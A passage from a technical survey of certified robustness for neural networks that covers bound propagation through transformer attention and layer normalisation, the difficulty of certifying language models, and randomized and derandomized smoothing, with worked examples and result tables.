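Vertex-Softmax avoids this loss. During backward substitution, each attention weight pⱼ has a coefficient cⱼ, a lower bound on what token j's value contributes to the margin. The verifier must minimize Σ cⱼpⱼ as each score varies within its own interval. This sum is an average of the coefficients, weighted by the exponentials of the scores. Raising one token's score moves the average towards that token's coefficient. The average is therefore lowest when tokens with coefficients below the average have their highest scores and the others have their lowest.

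The verifier doesn't know the minimum in advance, but it can sort the coefficients and try every cut-off. For K tokens that means K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ combinations. Take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 4, and suppose the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 2:

| Tokens with the highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| The first | 5/4 = 1.25 |
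| The first two | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| All three | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

The minimum is 1.20. Bounding each weight separately would give only 1.00, because each can be as low as 0.2, though not all at once.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method that uses only the coefficients and the separate score intervals can give a better bound. They combine Vertex-Softmax with CROWN in a verifier called Vertex-CROWN. The next table shows the share of correctly classified MNIST images that each method certified on small transformers.

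| Task | ℓ∞ radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large for two digits, but the certified shares remain low with all ten digits. By comparison, a network trained with CROWN-IBP had 93.0% certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3.

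Results were also modest for a complete transformer block, in which a small feedforward network follows the attention layer. On Fashion-MNIST, where clean accuracy was 70.8%, using the better of the two bounds for each rival class raised certified accuracy at radius 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.01 from 0.4% to 2.6%.

Vertex-CROWN can also compete with much slower methods. On one set of small attention blocks, it certified 62.5% of cases and took less than a tenth of a second, while branch and bound certified 50.0% with ten minutes per case. However, α-CROWN did better on a block with a shortcut around the attention layer.

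Longer sequences were harder to certify. On artificial attention problems at radius 0.02, Vertex-Softmax certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Looser bounds explain only part of this decline. As the length grew from 4 to 128 tokens, the average gap between the certified bound and the margin under attack rose from 0.46 to 0.54, while the margin under attack fell from 0.25 to 0.01.

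The remaining looseness comes from using separate intervals, which ignore how the quantities depend on each other. All the scores for one token depend on the same query, and the scores and values depend on the same input. The verifier also takes the worst case for each token's attention separately, even though there may be no single input that produces them all.

### Layer normalisation

Most transformers also normalise each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, but the standard deviation involves squares and a square root, and the division involves two perturbed quantities. A verifier can bound the square, the square root and the reciprocal above and below by lines, then bound the product of the centred entries and the reciprocal in the same way as the products in attention.

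Each step adds error, and the dependency problem returns. For a vector with two entries a and b, where a is larger, subtracting the mean makes the first entry (a − b)/2. The standard deviation is also (a − b)/2, so the normalised entry is always 1. But if (a − b)/2 can lie between 1 and 2, dividing one interval by the other gives a range from 0.5 to 2. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the upper end of this range can be enormous.

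Researchers often avoid the problem by changing the network. The vision transformers in the competition use batch normalisation, which is linear because it multiplies by fixed numbers after training. Liu and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation. Certificates for such networks do not apply to a standard transformer with the same number of layers.

### What a certificate for text would have to cover

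A norm ball describes small changes to an image reasonably well, if imperfectly, but replacing a word in a text makes the word's vector jump to another point. A ball around one word's vector may contain no other word, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that certifying such a ball may have little practical meaning for language. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse it.

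One alternative is to list the permitted changes, as Xu and colleagues did with synonyms. The certificate then covers only the listed words, not insertions, deletions or paraphrases, which can change the number and order of the tokens.

The competition's sentence classification set includes versions of each sentence with altered characters and words, as well as paraphrases by a language model. A large network turned every version into a vector, and the input region was the smallest 30-dimensional box containing these vectors. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 418 of the 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in the other 662.

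The verified network is a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons. The proof does not cover the large network that produces its input vectors, so the vector for a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any real sentence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, far too many to check one by one. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every possible text up to a given length. They argue that a practical proof needs a set of texts with a compact description, such as a grammar.

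They propose approximating a language model with a weighted automaton, a simpler finite-state model that existing methods can analyze exactly. They show how to rewrite the attention of a one-layer transformer as a step-by-step calculation and then fit an automaton to it. A statistical test checks whether the model and the automaton produce similar distributions of text.

The test's result holds only with a chosen confidence and within a tolerance, so it does not certify the model itself. The fitting step also quickly becomes impractical as the chosen length grows, because its table needs one row for every text up to that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a maximum length of two requires about 2.5 billion rows.

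Agarwal and colleagues also doubt that limiting the Lipschitz constant would work for language models. The limit applies to distances between vectors rather than to changes in text, and it would prevent attention from switching sharply from one token to another.

A language model's output is also harder to certify than a classifier's single label, because the model writes one token at a time and reads its own earlier tokens. To prove that a 100-token answer stays the same, a verifier would have to compare each chosen token with every other token in the vocabulary, which means about 5 million margins. That property is too strict for most purposes, because a harmless rewording should be acceptable, but nobody has a formula for a property such as "gives no dangerous medical advice".

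Existing white-box certificates for text are very far from this. Liu and colleagues certify sentiment classifiers with at most six layers, and they allow only one word's vector to change. NeuralSAT's developers are working on larger models with *ZonoGPT* (2026), a method for bounding GPT models.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list the other kinds of guarantee that researchers currently offer for large language models. Some researchers certify a filter placed around the model against limited changes to a prompt. Others give statistical guarantees for prompts drawn from a known distribution, or monitor a running system and enforce explicit rules on its actions. None of these methods bounds what the model itself would compute in the worst case.

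## Black-box certificates by adding noise

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and predicts the class that comes up most often. The larger the majority, the further an attacker has to move the input to overturn it. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than white-box methods do, but its guarantee applies to the majority vote instead of the original network.

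### Why researchers turned to noise

When Cohen and colleagues published their version in 2019, no white-box method worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Exact verifiers could handle at most about 100,000 neurons, and only in networks trained in ways that made them much less accurate. Faster, incomplete methods could handle larger networks, but still not ones large enough for ImageNet. They also either assumed a particular architecture, such as a chain of ReLU layers, or needed extensive changes for each new architecture.

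Smoothing avoids these problems because it treats the network as a function that turns an image into a label. It works with any architecture, including transformers, whose attention layers are still hard to bound.

Other researchers had already tried noise as a defence, without proving that it worked. According to Cohen and colleagues, the first proof came from Lecuyer and colleagues, with a method called PixelDP. It borrows from differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding enough noise to published statistics that changing one person's record hardly affects the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues applied this reasoning to changes in an image and trained the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Bai Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius for the same noise. Both radii were smaller than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues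 found the largest radius provable from the class probabilities alone.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the original network the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return for x + η. The noise η adds to every input entry an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If f returns the most likely class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then g's prediction stays the same within the ℓ2 radius

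R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The theorem makes no assumptions about f.

With σ = 0.5 and two classes with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A majority of 99% would raise R to 1.16. More noise also increases R if the majority stays the same, but it usually shrinks the majority because the image becomes harder to recognise.

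In the small network at (1, 0), noise with σ = 0.5 leaves the prediction unchanged with probability 0.9973, which gives R = 1.39. The original network f has zero margin at (1.25, −1.25), which is only 1.27 away. This is consistent with the certificate because R applies to the smoothed classifier g. At (1.25, −1.25), the inputs that f assigns to the rival class fill a 135-degree wedge, so noise produces the rival class 3/8 of the time and the original class 5/8 of the time, and g still returns the original class.

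### Why the worst case is a linear classifier

Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. Cohen and colleagues consider every base classifier that returns the original class with probability pA at x, and look for the one whose probability of returning that class falls the most at x + δ.

Moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies. Copies that lie far along δ become more likely, and those on the opposite side become less likely. The change in likelihood depends only on how far along δ a copy lies. The most vulnerable classifier therefore assigns the rival class to the copies furthest along δ, up to a total probability of 1 − pA. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, so it is a linear classifier.

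This boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the move, the original class has probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, moving the input by 0.3 reduces the majority from 90% to 75%, and moving it by 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Since the base classifier could be this linear one, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA alone. If f really is linear, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and certifies the exact distance to its boundary.

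Later papers restated the theorem as a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, the function Φ⁻¹(pA(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With two classes, the prediction changes when pA = 0.5, where this function is zero. Dividing its value at x by 1/σ gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), the same calculation as dividing a white-box network's margin by its Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt gets a small constant from its orthogonal weights, while smoothing gets one from the noise and requires no knowledge of the weights.

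### Estimating the majority

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and choose the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001.
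4. If the bound is above one half, certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.897. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.632 instead of 0.641.

Even if every copy agrees, the sample cannot show that pA is 1. The lower bound in that case is α^(1/n), which limits the radius:

| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius | With σ = 0.5 |
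|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Ten times as many copies add little, so certifying large radii requires more noise.

A prediction without a radius needs fewer copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds per image. The program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, but on only 1% when they used 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving an image almost to the certified radius. The prediction of g stays the same there, but the vote may be nearly tied, so the program will often abstain.

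### Results on ImageNet

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. A network trained only on clean images classifies such noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on noisy images. They certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0, the first practical certificates at those radii on full-size ImageNet photographs.

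Training on noisy images reduces accuracy on clean ones and rules out ready-made classifiers. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, instead removes most of the noise before classification. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together form a single base classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they can already denoise images at many noise levels. The method selects the level that matches σ and removes all the noise in one step.

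The denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly, so the denoised image can be unlike any in the classifier's training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the noise during training to make the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, then trains the classifier on that image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate denoiser. It trains one network to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then trains that network to classify noisy images directly.

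| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | 57% to 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 500 |
| Diffusion denoiser, unchanged classifier | 59% to 73% | 62% | 54% | 30% | 100 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 67% to 76% | 68% | 59% | 39% | 100 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68% to 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 100 |
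| Lei and colleagues | up to 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 500 |

Clean accuracy is given as a range because larger radii need more noise. The 64% in the fourth row comes from only 100 test images, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Results for the same method can also differ between papers. Lei and colleagues tested the diffusion denoiser on 500 images with a different classifier, also unchanged, and certified 41.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 54% in the table.

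*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) returns to differential privacy. It treats the steps of a diffusion model as a sequence of private computations and combines their guarantees, which lets the denoising adapt to each image. The paper reports higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Confidence and computing time

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. They add that lowering this chance, α, would require far more noisy copies, but the theorem suggests otherwise. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, reducing α from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the certified radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. White-box certificates are not absolute in practice either, because of rounding errors and software bugs.

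Computing time is a more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one GPU. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, whereas LiResNet's Lipschitz certificates for the same images took less than a minute. Diffusion models can make smoothing even slower. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes per image for DensePure, which denoises in several steps and repeats the process.

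Their own network is much faster because it classifies each noisy copy in a single pass. A smaller version took 6 seconds per image with 10,000 copies and certified 45.2% of images at radius 1.0. With 100,000 copies, it took 53 seconds and certified 45.6%, so the extra sampling helped little.

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its errors once on sample inputs. Its guarantee covers later inputs with high probability, but this kind of calibration assumes that those inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, which may not be true of an attacker's inputs.

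In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the network with a linear approximation around the input. They calculate how noise would spread through this approximation, then sample from a simple distribution over the classes. The method needs no training on noise and made certification up to 494 times as fast on small devices. Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as formal, but their confidence bound covers only the sampling. The linear approximation is accurate for small noise, but smoothing uses large noise. Unless the approximation error is also bounded, the computed radius may be larger than the smoothing theorem allows.

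### Why the ℓ∞ radius shrinks

For an input with d values, the ℓ∞ radius is smaller than the ℓ2 radius by a factor of √d, or 388 for ImageNet. A certificate at ℓ2 radius 1 therefore allows each pixel value to change by only 0.66/255. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With a 90% majority, that radius requires noise with σ = 9.5, almost ten times the full range of a pixel, and no classifier could recognise an image with that much noise.

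Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and for ℓ1 they did. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise to certify 60% of ImageNet images at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 39% at radius 4. For ℓ∞, three papers from 2020 found that changing the noise does not help much.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that the variance of the noise in nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to d. To protect every possible base classifier, the noise has to make noisy copies of the original input hard to tell apart from noisy copies of any permitted changed input. A change of ε to every pixel has ℓ2 length ε√d, and at least d/2 such changes are at right angles to each other, so the noise has to be large in all these directions at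 once. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is already close to the best that smoothing can do.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent in each pixel, where the certified radius depends on d in much the same way as with Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues' broader result covers any noise, even noise chosen separately for each input, and shows that smoothing cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d.

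These limits apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities under noise. White-box methods use more information and can certify larger ℓ∞ radii, though so far only on small images. On CIFAR-10, the gap depends on the radius. By adding noise, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 images at ℓ2 radius 0.5, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. The best white-box network in the 2026 competition benchmark certified 66.0% at 2/255. At ℓ2 radius 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6%, but this covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 4.6/255, whereas white-box networks certify about 35% at 8/255.

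For ℓ2, high resolution is less of a problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that people can still recognise a large image under noise that would ruin a small one, because neighbouring pixels share much of their information. Larger images therefore allow a larger σ and a larger ℓ2 radius.

### Smoothing without randomness

If the noise has only a few possible values, a program can try them all and count the votes exactly. This method is called derandomized smoothing, and its certificates hold with certainty. In 2020, Levine and Feizi introduced a version against attackers who may change a small square patch of an image in any way. Their base classifier takes only a narrow vertical band of the image as input, and the program runs it on every possible band.

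Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and the bands are 4 pixels wide and wrap around the edges. There are 32 bands, and a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. If one class receives 25 votes and another receives 5, the attacker can move at most 8 votes from the first class to the second. The first class would still lead 17 to 13, so the prediction is certified. If the votes were 22 to 8, the attacker could reverse the result.

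The method needs only 32 runs and no knowledge of the weights. Levine and Feizi later also developed a deterministic method for ℓ1 perturbations. In 2024, Saha and colleagues applied derandomized smoothing to malware classifiers. Gaussian noise can take infinitely many values, so this approach cannot remove the uncertainty from the ℓ2 certificates above.

### Noise and weights compared

At ℓ2 radius 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters certifies 22.4% of images and has a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Smoothing certified 37% in 2019, and Lei and colleagues' method certifies 51.2%. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 74% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies only 41.2% even at the smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

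The test conditions differ. Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, while LipNeXt's certificates would always hold in exact arithmetic. The smoothing results come from samples of 100 to 500 images, though the margin of error for the sample of 500 is only about 4 percentage points. The diffusion-based methods also use a large pretrained model. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, and run both on 10,000 noisy copies of each image, whereas LipNeXt runs once per image.

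None of these differences is likely to explain a gap of almost 29 points between LipNeXt and the network of Lei and colleagues. A more plausible cause is that Lipschitz networks have to meet strict conditions on every layer, whereas smoothing works with a base classifier of any architecture. Cohen and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2019, when smoothing beat a white-box method on CIFAR-10 at all but the smallest radii, even with the same small architecture. The white-box training had restricted the weights so severely that many became zero.

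The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. Lei and colleagues certify 61.4% of images at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt with generated training images certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42. LipNeXt has the higher clean accuracy, 92.7% compared with 83.6%.

### Statistical bounds in verifiers

Some white-box verifiers now offer sampling for networks too large for their usual methods. One is NNV, which took part in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that turns the errors on a sample into a limit on future errors.

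The verifier draws m random inputs from the perturbation ball and computes a score for each, such as the distance between the network's output and a simpler model's prediction. It then takes one of the highest scores as the limit. If it uses the highest, and more than 0.1% of inputs in the ball score above that limit, the chance that all m draws missed those inputs is less than 0.999ᵐ, which is below 0.1% for m = 6,905. If the verifier uses the second-highest score, so that one extreme value cannot set the limit, it needs 9,230 inputs for the same guarantee.

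*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) used 9,230 inputs to check an object detector called TinyYOLO. The verifier computed a set of outputs for a simpler model, enlarged it by the limit on the errors, and checked that no output in the enlarged set violated the property. All three randomly chosen properties passed, in about two minutes each. The running time depends on how long the network takes to evaluate, not on the number of unstable neurons.

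The technique also suits networks that label every pixel of an image. With ordinary smoothing, each pixel's certificate has its own chance of error, and across 100,000 pixels these chances add up. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) bounds all the outputs together, so one probability covers the whole image. An earlier version had to train a small network as the simpler model, which failed when many pixels could change. The 2025 method instead encloses a sample of outputs in a convex shape and uses conformal inference to bound how far other outputs lie outside it.

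This guarantee is weaker than a robustness certificate because an attacker can search for the inputs it doesn't cover. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of random inputs in the ball give outputs inside the computed set. In the small network at ℓ∞ radius 1.255, just beyond the true limit of 1.25, only 0.08% of the inputs in the square change the prediction, so a statement about 99.9% of the square would be true even though an attacker could change the prediction by moving to the bottom right corner. Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but its theorem turns the estimated vote into a guarantee for every input within the radius.
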